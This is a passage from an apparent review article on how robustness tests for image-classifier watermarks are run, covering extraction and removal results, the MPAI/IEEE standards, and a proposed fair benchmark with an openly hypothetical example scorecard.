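Average accuracy can also hide damage the owner does to the model while embedding the mark. Lukas and colleagues noticed that with some schemes, such as Content and Jia's, the source model might unlearn a whole class.

If a test set has K classes of equal size and the network labels one of them with accuracy a, getting every image in that class wrong lowers the average accuracy by a/K. For their CIFAR-10 network, the drop would be about 0.94/10, or 9.4 percentage points, which would be easy to notice. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the drop is at most 0.1 points, which is probably less than the ordinary variation between two training runs.

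Both schemes are prone to this failure because their trigger images are pictures from one class with a small added pattern. In the ImageNet test of Jia's scheme, the network was meant to label a tiger shark as a hammerhead only if the picture contained a small square, but it could have learned to label every tiger shark as a hammerhead. It would still have done well in the test, because the source model would return all the planted labels and its average accuracy would hardly change. The mark would probably survive extraction too, because the copy would learn the rule from ordinary pictures of tiger sharks. But customers would get a wrong answer for every tiger shark, and the error would be easy to notice. Nothing in the results shows that this happened, but average accuracy could not have revealed it.

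### Where the two evaluations disagree

Six schemes that owners check with trigger sets appear in both large evaluations. The table compares their extraction results on CIFAR-10, applying Lukas and colleagues' thresholds to Lee and colleagues' percentages so that both sets of results are judged by the same criteria. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different networks and trigger images.

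| Scheme | Trigger labels left, Lee and colleagues (%) | Threshold, Lukas and colleagues (%) | Verdict at that threshold | Retraining by Lukas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2.0 | 7.2 | Removed | Removed |
| Noise | 3.6 | 48.7 | Removed | Removed |
| Frontier Stitching | 8.0 | 53.3 | Removed | Removed |
| Jia | 52.0 | 5.2 | Kept | Kept |
| Adi | 24.0 | 15.0 | Kept | Removed |
| Unrelated | 95.3 | 14.9 | Kept | Removed |

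The verdicts agree for four schemes and conflict for two, Adi's scheme and Unrelated. These are the only schemes in the table whose trigger images come from outside the network's task.

The attackers' queries probably explain the pattern. In the study by Lukas and colleagues, the attacker submitted only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. In the other study, the attacker added CIFAR-100 pictures, which are also outside the task and could pass on the planted behaviour.

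Another result from Lukas and colleagues supports this explanation. Their Unrelated mark, which used handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, was lost when the attacker queried with CIFAR-10 pictures but survived Knockoff Nets, which queried with general photographs. The support is only partial because the Content and Noise marks survived Knockoff Nets too. Pictures from another dataset also don't always transfer the mark to the copy. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, which added pictures from CIFAR-10, the copy returned none of Unrelated's planted labels.

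Because a test result is only an upper bound on robustness, the lower result counts, and Unrelated does not survive extraction on CIFAR-10. A thief would not need all 50,000 pictures to remove it, either. Lukas and colleagues found that transfer learning produced an accurate enough copy from about 5,000 pictures, the number that Lee and colleagues gave their attacker, and that it removed both disputed marks when given the full set. The 95.3 per cent therefore applies to one way of making a copy, and a thief with similar resources may have had a better one.

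Jia's scheme shows that the choice of threshold can determine whether a watermark passes or fails before any attack. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 source model returned only 15.54 per cent of the planted labels. They consider this too low for an ownership claim, and it fails their 80 per cent threshold. However, it is three times the 5.18 per cent threshold, so the watermark passes under that one.

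We cannot tell from either number whether 15.54 per cent is good evidence. The lower threshold applies to a particular set of trigger images, pictures of deer with a small square and the planted label "frog". Xiao and colleagues used a different set, and their unmarked model gave the planted label for 17.5 per cent of it. A score of 15.54 per cent would be worthless as evidence if unmarked models did the same on the triggers of Lee and colleagues, but strong evidence if they scored only 2 or 3 per cent. Finding out would require testing unmarked models on those same triggers.

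Unlike the other practices described here, the 80 per cent threshold tends to make watermarks look weaker than they are.

### Four recent papers

Four schemes from 2025 and 2026 show how far testing has changed since the two evaluations. They are ChainMarks (Choi and colleagues), NeuralMark (*Hashed Watermark as a Filter*), the Class-Feature Watermark (Xiao and colleagues) and SEW (Qiu and colleagues).

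| | ChainMarks | NeuralMark | Class-Feature Watermark | SEW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 removal attacks, including four kinds of extraction; ambiguity | Forging, overwriting, fine-tuning, pruning | Extraction followed by removal | Four that reconstruct triggers; fine-tuning; fine-pruning |
| Adaptive attacker | For ambiguity only | Knows the marked layer and overwrites it by the same method | WRK, designed against older marks | Adds noise to incoming pictures |
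| Image collections | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Five classification tasks | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-20, ImageNette | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
| Decision threshold | Calculated for each model, p = 0.01 | Calculated, 88.28% of bits | Comparison with an unmarked model | None stated |
| Accuracy limit | 90% of the source model's accuracy | No figure | Trade-off curves | No figure |

The lists of attacks have improved most. ChainMarks was tested against 16 removal attacks, drawn largely from the list of Lukas and colleagues, while most older schemes had been tested against two or three attacks of any kind. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that transfer learning defeats their scheme. Xiao and colleagues test extraction and removal in sequence, and they plot how quickly older marks fade as accuracy falls, rather than relying on a single cut-off. The NeuralMark tests give the attacker the mark's location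 and the original training data, which is more than many earlier papers allowed.

Averaging repeated experiments has also improved testing, because a lucky run is less likely to decide the result. Choi and colleagues average 20 experiments, and Qiu and colleagues average three.

The ChainMarks results are still hard to interpret, because the main table reports only whether each mark was "robust" or "vulnerable". It doesn't separate attacks that failed because they lowered the network's accuracy too much from attacks that left the mark readable. Averaged over the attacks, the test accuracy of the ChainMarks networks on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.5 to 78 per cent. This is below the limit of about 82 per cent, so at least one attack must have failed for lowering accuracy too much. On average the networks kept 67 per cent of their trigger labels, which suggests that many marks did stay readable.

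The verdicts also depend on the threshold. After transfer learning on CIFAR-10, ChainMarks had a p-value of 0.012, just above the limit of 0.01. It would have counted as a survivor at the limit of 0.05 that Lukas and colleagues used. But by Choi and colleagues' figures for a ResNet-18, a p-value of 0.012 corresponds to only 11 or 12 matches out of 100. With random labels and ten classes, an unmarked model reaches 12 matches about three times in ten. Choi and colleagues also set the thresholds for the four rival schemes by a different method, the normal curve fitted to unmarked models, so the verdicts in the table aren't directly comparable.

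Qiu and colleagues report the numbers for SEW, but their tests leave obvious gaps. They ran the removal attacks with the default settings from the original code unless they stated otherwise. This is convenient and easy to repeat, but defaults that suit one network may be weak on another. That may be why Neural Dehydration did much less damage to Exp in their tests than in those of the attack's designers.

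Qiu and colleagues tested SEW against fine-tuning at learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, a wider range than many earlier papers used. The watermark weakened only when the rate was high enough to ruin the classifier. But they don't mention lowering the rate afterwards, which Gan and colleagues did. Some of SEW's apparent robustness could therefore come from an attack that didn't let the classifier recover at a lower rate.

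The tests of SEW and NeuralMark both leave out extraction. For NeuralMark the result is predictable, since a copy trained from scratch doesn't inherit a message from the owner's weights. For SEW the result is unknown. Qiu and colleagues argue that a thief who could extract a copy would rather train an independent network, but the thief may have pictures without the labels needed to do that. They also point out that SEW is meant for published models, whose weights a thief can simply download, but a thief with the weights can still use the network to label pictures for a copy. SEW protects its mark against reconstruction by making the network ignore near misses. Ordinary queries may therefore reveal very little of the mark, which could make it easier to lose in a copy.

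## What a fair benchmark would measure

A designer who wants to test a new watermark thoroughly can use the attack code that two research groups have released and the test procedure that a standards organisation has published. Each of the three covers something the others leave out.

### Toolboxes and guidelines

Lukas and colleagues released the Watermark-Robustness-Toolbox, a PyTorch program that contains all eleven schemes and all 29 attacks from their study. They published their complete results with it, so anyone can check the verdicts or run a new scheme against the same attackers. Their guidelines, which they call a minimal checklist, have five points:

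- Test on a small image collection, on one with large pictures and on one with many classes (ImageNet covers the last two), and state how many pictures and true labels the attacker had.
- Give a method for deriving the decision threshold.
- State all the settings of the scheme and the attacks, and try several.
- Report the accuracy for each class.
- Report how long embedding and removal take compared with training a network from scratch.

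None of the five requires adaptive attacks or attacks in sequence, although Lukas and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that attackers don't adapt.

Lee and colleagues fill part of that gap with their attack code, wm-eval-zoo, and their advice on testing. They recommend running every strong attack known at the time, adding adaptive versions, and searching for the settings that do the most damage. They also want tests on more datasets than MNIST and CIFAR, and tests of counterfeit ownership that begin by removing the owner's watermark.

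Their list has no test for false accusations, and it needs one. They advise designers to give all trigger images the same label, which helps a mark survive fine-tuning but makes false matches more likely. A benchmark that measured only removal would reward this choice, even though it could harm honest competitors.

### The MPAI and IEEE standards

MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence) is an international non-profit that writes technical standards. Its first specification for neural network watermarks covers tests of a watermark's effect on the network's performance, the watermark's robustness and the computation it requires. The engineering association IEEE (2023) adopted this specification as IEEE 3304-2023. MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025) keeps these tests and adds fingerprints. IEEE (2026) adopted version 1 of that specification as IEEE 3309-2026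 and published it in June.

The robustness test has hardly changed since MPAI's first version:

1. The tester trains M unmarked networks and picks D messages.
2. The tester embeds each message in each network. This gives M × D marked networks, and the M unmarked ones stay in the test.
3. The tester applies one modification, at one strength, to all M × (D + 1) networks.
4. The tester runs the detector on every network and counts the false positives (unmarked networks it flags) and the false negatives (marked networks it misses). Both counts are then divided by M × (D + 1).
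5. The tester reads the message from every network and averages the share of wrong symbols.
6. The tester repeats steps 3 to 5 at other strengths, and then with other modifications.

| Modification | Range |
|---|---|
| Adding Gaussian noise to the weights of one or more layers | 0.1 to 0.3 times the standard deviation of the layer's weights |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 1 to 90 per cent, or up to 99.99 per cent in a single layer |
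| Pruning random weights | 1 to 10 per cent |
| Storing weights with less precision | 32 bits down to 2 |
| Fine-tuning or transfer learning | Up to half the original number of epochs |
| Knowledge distillation | 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples, 1 to 100 epochs, various designs |
| Overwriting | 2 to 4 further marks |

The list includes extraction by knowledge distillation but no adaptive attacks. Overwriting comes closest, since it uses the scheme's own embedding method. The list also omits neuron reordering, weight shifting, reconstructed trigger images, evasion, false claims and attacks used in sequence. The robustness test sets no limit on accuracy loss. The tester runs only the modifications that one of the parties requests, so a test can follow the standard and still leave out distillation.

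The false-positive rate should be calculated over the M unmarked networks, since only they can produce a false positive, but the tester divides by all M × (D + 1) networks. With ten networks and nine messages, the test covers 100 networks, ten of them unmarked. If a detector wrongly flags five of those ten, its false-positive rate is 50 per cent, yet the tester reports 5 per cent. Using more messages would lower the reported rate further, even if the detector still flagged half of the unmarked networks. The average share of wrong symbols has a similar flaw, because it includes unmarked networks, which have no message to recover. About half of the bits read from them would be wrong by chance, so in this example a perfect mark would score 5 per cent wrong bits instead of zero.

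MPAI also assumes that a method's performance doesn't depend on which secret key is used. This is doubtful for any trigger set whose images all share one label, since unmarked models favour some classes.

MPAI's *Neural Network Watermarking* (May 2026) applies the procedure to Uchida's scheme, Adi's scheme and No-Constraint Traceability, which writes the mark directly into randomly chosen weights. The classifiers were a VGG16 and a small ResNet8, both trained on CIFAR-10. There are no results for distillation, and overwriting was tested only on No-Constraint Traceability.

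Many of the marks survived in networks too inaccurate to be worth stealing. After the testers pruned 90 per cent of the VGG16's weights, every bit of Uchida's message was still correct, but the classification error had risen by 763 per cent. A network that starts with an error of about 10 per cent and ends up guessing among ten classes would show roughly that increase. The result at 50 per cent pruning is better evidence of robustness, since the message was intact and the error had grown by only about a tenth. All three marks survived ten epochs of fine-tuning, but the error changed by at most 0.1 per cent, so the extra training had probably hardly moved the weights.

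In this procedure, the tester modifies the unmarked networks in the same way as the marked ones. This step is worth keeping in a fair benchmark because it shows whether fine-tuning or pruning can make an unmarked network appear to be watermarked. Few of the academic tests check this.

### Who chooses first

Lukas and colleagues let the owner and the attacker each choose their settings from a payoff table, in which a successful attack earns the surrogate model's test accuracy and a failed one earns zero. If V[i, j] is the entry for the owner's setting i and the attacker's setting j, their formula amounts to

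owner: i* = the i with the smallest maxⱼ V[i, j]

attacker: j* = the j with the largest V[i*, j]

(Their text puts the attacker's settings in the rows, but the formula only works with the owner's there, as here.)

They call the result a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by switching alone. The formula need not give one. Suppose an owner can entangle a mark weakly or strongly, and that the weak version survives only fine-tuning and the strong version only extraction:

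| | Fine-tuning | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak entanglement | 0 | 90 |
| Strong entanglement | 92 | 0 |

The worst case is 90 with weak entanglement and 92 with strong entanglement, so the owner picks weak, the attacker responds with extraction, and the formula gives 90. But an owner who knew that extraction was coming would switch to strong entanglement and cut the payoff to zero. The attacker would then switch to fine-tuning, and the owner would go back to weak entanglement. This cycle would repeat, so no cell in the table is an equilibrium.

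This game has an equilibrium if both sides choose at random. If the owner picks strong entanglement with probability q, fine-tuning gives the attacker an average payoff of 92q, and extraction gives 90(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 90/182, or about 0.49, where the payoff is 45.5, half of what the formula gives.

The formula describes an owner who commits first and an attacker who sees the choice and responds. This order is sensible for a security test, since the owner has to release the network before anyone can steal it. The order changes how badly a scheme fails but not whether it fails, so the verdicts of Lukas and colleagues stand. A scheme they call robust has a row of zeros, and because no payoff is negative, the random version of the game can have a value of zero only if such a row exists.

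Keeping the setting secret would gain the owner the difference between 90 and 45.5, but a sequence of attacks can remove most of that gain. Suppose that extracting a copy and then fine-tuning it scores 88 against weak entanglement and 89 against strong. The thief is then sure of at least 88 without having to guess the setting. A table that lists only single attacks, not sequences of them, therefore overstates the value of secrecy.

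### Building the pools of networks

A benchmark needs many pirated copies, which a method should flag, and many independent networks, which it should not. Two recent studies of fingerprinting, where the owner leaves the network unchanged, show how to build both pools. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used nine pirated and nine independent networks to choose its fingerprints and thresholds, then tested the method on separate pools of 120 pirated and 120 independent networks. The pirated ones came from six attacks with 20 variants each, and the independent ones from six network designs with 20 training runs each. Three of those designs were not among the first nine independent networks, so the test included designs that had not been used to tune the method.

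Their main score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy gets a higher matching score than a randomly chosen independent network. A value of 0.5 is chance. An average over attacks can hide a failure against one of them, and a thief would choose that attack. ADV-TRA, one of the older methods they tested, had an AUC of 0.799 on CIFAR-10 across all six attacks. It scored 1.000 against fine-tuning alone but 0.025 against adversarial training, which means that the copies nearly always matched the owner's network less closely than independent networks did.

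Geng and colleagues also report how many copies each method detects when it is allowed to wrongly flag 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of independent networks. These figures are closer to what an owner needs. But 1 per cent of 120 networks is just over one network, so the strictest threshold depends on how one or two training runs happened to turn out.

*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to build such pools by using checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training. It skips the earliest ones, whose answers are almost random, and then takes one at regular intervals. In its most extreme setting, with only one fully trained network in each pool, it reached an AUC of 0.936 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.676 for MetaV, an earlier method with the same purpose. Checkpoints are a good way to design a fingerprint with less computation, but a poor way to count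 false accusations, because ten checkpoints from one training run tend to make the same mistakes and can't replace networks from ten competitors.

A third study, *DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compared 25 methods of marking datasets, which are meant to reveal whether a network was trained on the marked data. It tested them under the same conditions and found none that was best everywhere. When several people had marked their data, some methods had high false-positive rates for users who had nothing to do with the network. The same could happen with classifiers if many companies adopt one scheme, so a fair pool of innocent networks should include some that carry another owner's mark.

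### A specification

The table sets out a benchmark that combines these pieces. "Published" means at least one of the works discussed here recommends or uses the practice. "Adapted" means the practice is a changed version of a published one, and "new" means none of the works proposes it. The combination is also new.

| Part | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | Share of copies detected, at a threshold that accuses at most one unmarked model in 1,000 | Adapted |
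| Unmarked models | Separate, varied pools for setting the threshold and for checking it | Adapted |
| Accuracy | Curves of watermark accuracy against accuracy loss, and accuracy for each class | Published |
| Attacker's budget | At least two fixed levels of pictures, labels, queries and computing time | Adapted |
| Attacks | Known, adaptive and sequential attacks at their most damaging settings | Published |
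| Ownership test | Evasion, and false claims against the pool of unmarked models | Adapted |
| Variety | Several image collections, network designs, random seeds and keys | Published |
| Hidden keys | Attack teams never see the keys they are attacking | New |
| Updates | Numbered lists of attacks, with older schemes tested again | New |

**False accusations.** Fixing the false-accusation rate first makes schemes comparable, because a designer can no longer gain robustness by loosening the test. A rate of one in 1,000 is stricter than the 5 per cent that Lukas and colleagues used, but an accusation of theft should need stronger evidence than an ordinary laboratory result. Testing at that rate requires about 3,000 unmarked models. Training them on CIFAR-10, where Lukas and colleagues needed an hour for each network, would cost about $1,300, and an organiser could use the same models for every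 scheme. Training that many on ImageNet is too expensive for most groups, but 300 networks would cost about $12,900 and support a claim of one in 100.

The pool of innocent networks should include those most likely to be mistaken for stolen copies. Some should be adversarially trained, some built from public pre-trained networks, and some fine-tuned and pruned in the same way as the stolen copies. Part of the pool has to stay private so that designers can't tune their schemes to avoid flagging those particular networks.

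If a benchmark sets a single limit on accuracy loss, such as 5 points, an attack that lowers the copy's accuracy by 4.9 points counts fully and one that lowers it by 5.1 points doesn't count at all. To avoid this, the tester can plot the lowest watermark accuracy that any attack reached at each level of accuracy loss. The curve shows readers how much accuracy a thief would have to give up to weaken the watermark. Readers can then look at the losses that matter for their product, which would differ between a medical company and a seller of novelty camera filters.

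A fair benchmark would also report accuracy for each class, to expose a watermark that spoils only one. ImageNet's usual test set has only 50 pictures per class, so at 75 per cent accuracy a class result has a standard error of about six points, and the worst of a thousand classes will show a large drop by chance even if the watermark does no harm. The tester should therefore compare that drop with the worst class drop between two unmarked models.

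**Budgets.** Lukas and colleagues call an attack fast if it takes less than a quarter of the original training time and slow if it takes more than three quarters. A benchmark could use those two limits for computing time. The organiser would also fix how many pictures the attacker gets, how many of them have true labels, and whether the attacker may start from a pre-trained network. A limit on queries matters only for an attacker with black-box access, since one who has the model file can label any number of pictures with it.

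Running every possible sequence of attacks would take too long, but a short list would catch the known failures: transfer learning followed by label smoothing, extraction followed by a removal attack, and reordering followed by anything else. The tester should run each adaptive attack alongside its ordinary version and keep the more damaging result. A scheme's designers know its weak points best, so they should have to submit the strongest attack they can think of along with the scheme.

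To score evasion, the tester counts how many trigger labels still match when the thief's filter is on, and how many ordinary pictures the network misclassifies because of the filter. For false claims, an accuser prepares a key without seeing the benchmark's networks, and the tester counts how many unmarked networks the key would wrongly identify as stolen. This second test reuses the existing pool of unmarked networks and takes little extra work.

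A fair benchmark should hide the watermark keys from the attack teams, because a real thief has to choose attack settings without being able to measure watermark accuracy. An organiser could hold the keys, let teams submit their networks after trying to remove the watermarks, and publish the scores later. Each score reveals a little about the key, so teams would get few attempts and the organiser would draw new keys for every round.

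A blind attacker who knows the scheme can still embed a practice watermark in their own network, tune the attack on it, and use the same settings on the stolen network. Benchmark teams should be free to do this. Their results would show what a competent thief can achieve, which could be compared with the payoff table's results for a perfectly informed one. A large difference would suggest that the choice of settings matters more than the attack itself.

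**Updates.** A new attack can only lower a scheme's score, so every result should include the version number of the attack list used. MPAI has a process for adding new schemes to its specification. The proponent sends a request and, if a committee accepts it, supplies a description, documented code and the training details. MPAI has no such process for adding new attacks, though a benchmark needs one at least as much.

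Old schemes also have to keep running. Lee and colleagues left two of their eleven schemes in separate software because converting them would have taken too much work. MPAI's reference software requires only a Python class with functions that embed and detect the mark, and Ren and colleagues use a similar arrangement for dataset marks. With a fixed interface like this, an organiser can rerun an old scheme against a new attack.

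### One scheme, two verdicts

A hypothetical watermarking scheme uses 100 trigger images with random labels on a ten-class task. With a threshold of 21 matches, the calculated chance of a false accusation is 0.08 per cent. The tester embeds the mark in 20 networks, each with its own random seed and key, and runs each attack once on every network.

Both thieves have the model file. The first has 5,000 unlabelled pictures, a quarter of the original training time and no pre-trained network. The second has 50,000 unlabelled pictures, the full training time and a public pre-trained network. Both are plausible, since the first has about as many pictures as the attacker in Lee's study and the second about as many as the attacker in Lukas's. All figures in the scorecard are made up. Those in brackets are the average accuracy loss in percentage points.

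| Measure | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Detected after fine-tuning at a high learning rate | 20 of 20 (2) | 20 of 20 (1) |
| Detected after unlearning reconstructed triggers | 19 of 20 (4) | 18 of 20 (2) |
| Detected after extraction | 3 of 20 (9) | 4 of 20 (2) |
| Detected after extraction, then fine-tuning | 1 of 20 (10) | 1 of 20 (3) |
| Lowest detection within a five-point loss | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
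| Unmarked models accused | 2 of 3,000 | 2 of 3,000 |
| Unmarked models convicted by a false claim | 1,900 of 3,000 | 1,900 of 3,000 |

The scheme catches 95 per cent of copies made with the small budget and 5 per cent of those made with the large one. Its designers could fairly call it robust against the thief with the small budget, yet extraction removes the mark about equally well with either budget. The thief with the small budget fails only because the copy is too inaccurate to count. If the limit on lost accuracy had been ten points instead of five, the scheme would have failed with both budgets.

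Even the good verdict is less certain than it looks. With 19 detections out of 20, the true detection rate could be as low as about 75 per cent. The verdict also assumes that the first thief has no pre-trained network. Lukas and colleagues used one to make accurate copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers from about as many pictures, so giving the thief one might be enough to change the first verdict to the second.

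The last row shows a problem regardless of the thief's budget. A dishonest accuser with a prepared key could make nearly two thirds of innocent networks appear stolen, while random matches led to only two false accusations. Both figures describe the same scheme at the same threshold, so a scorecard that listed only one kind of error would have hidden the other.
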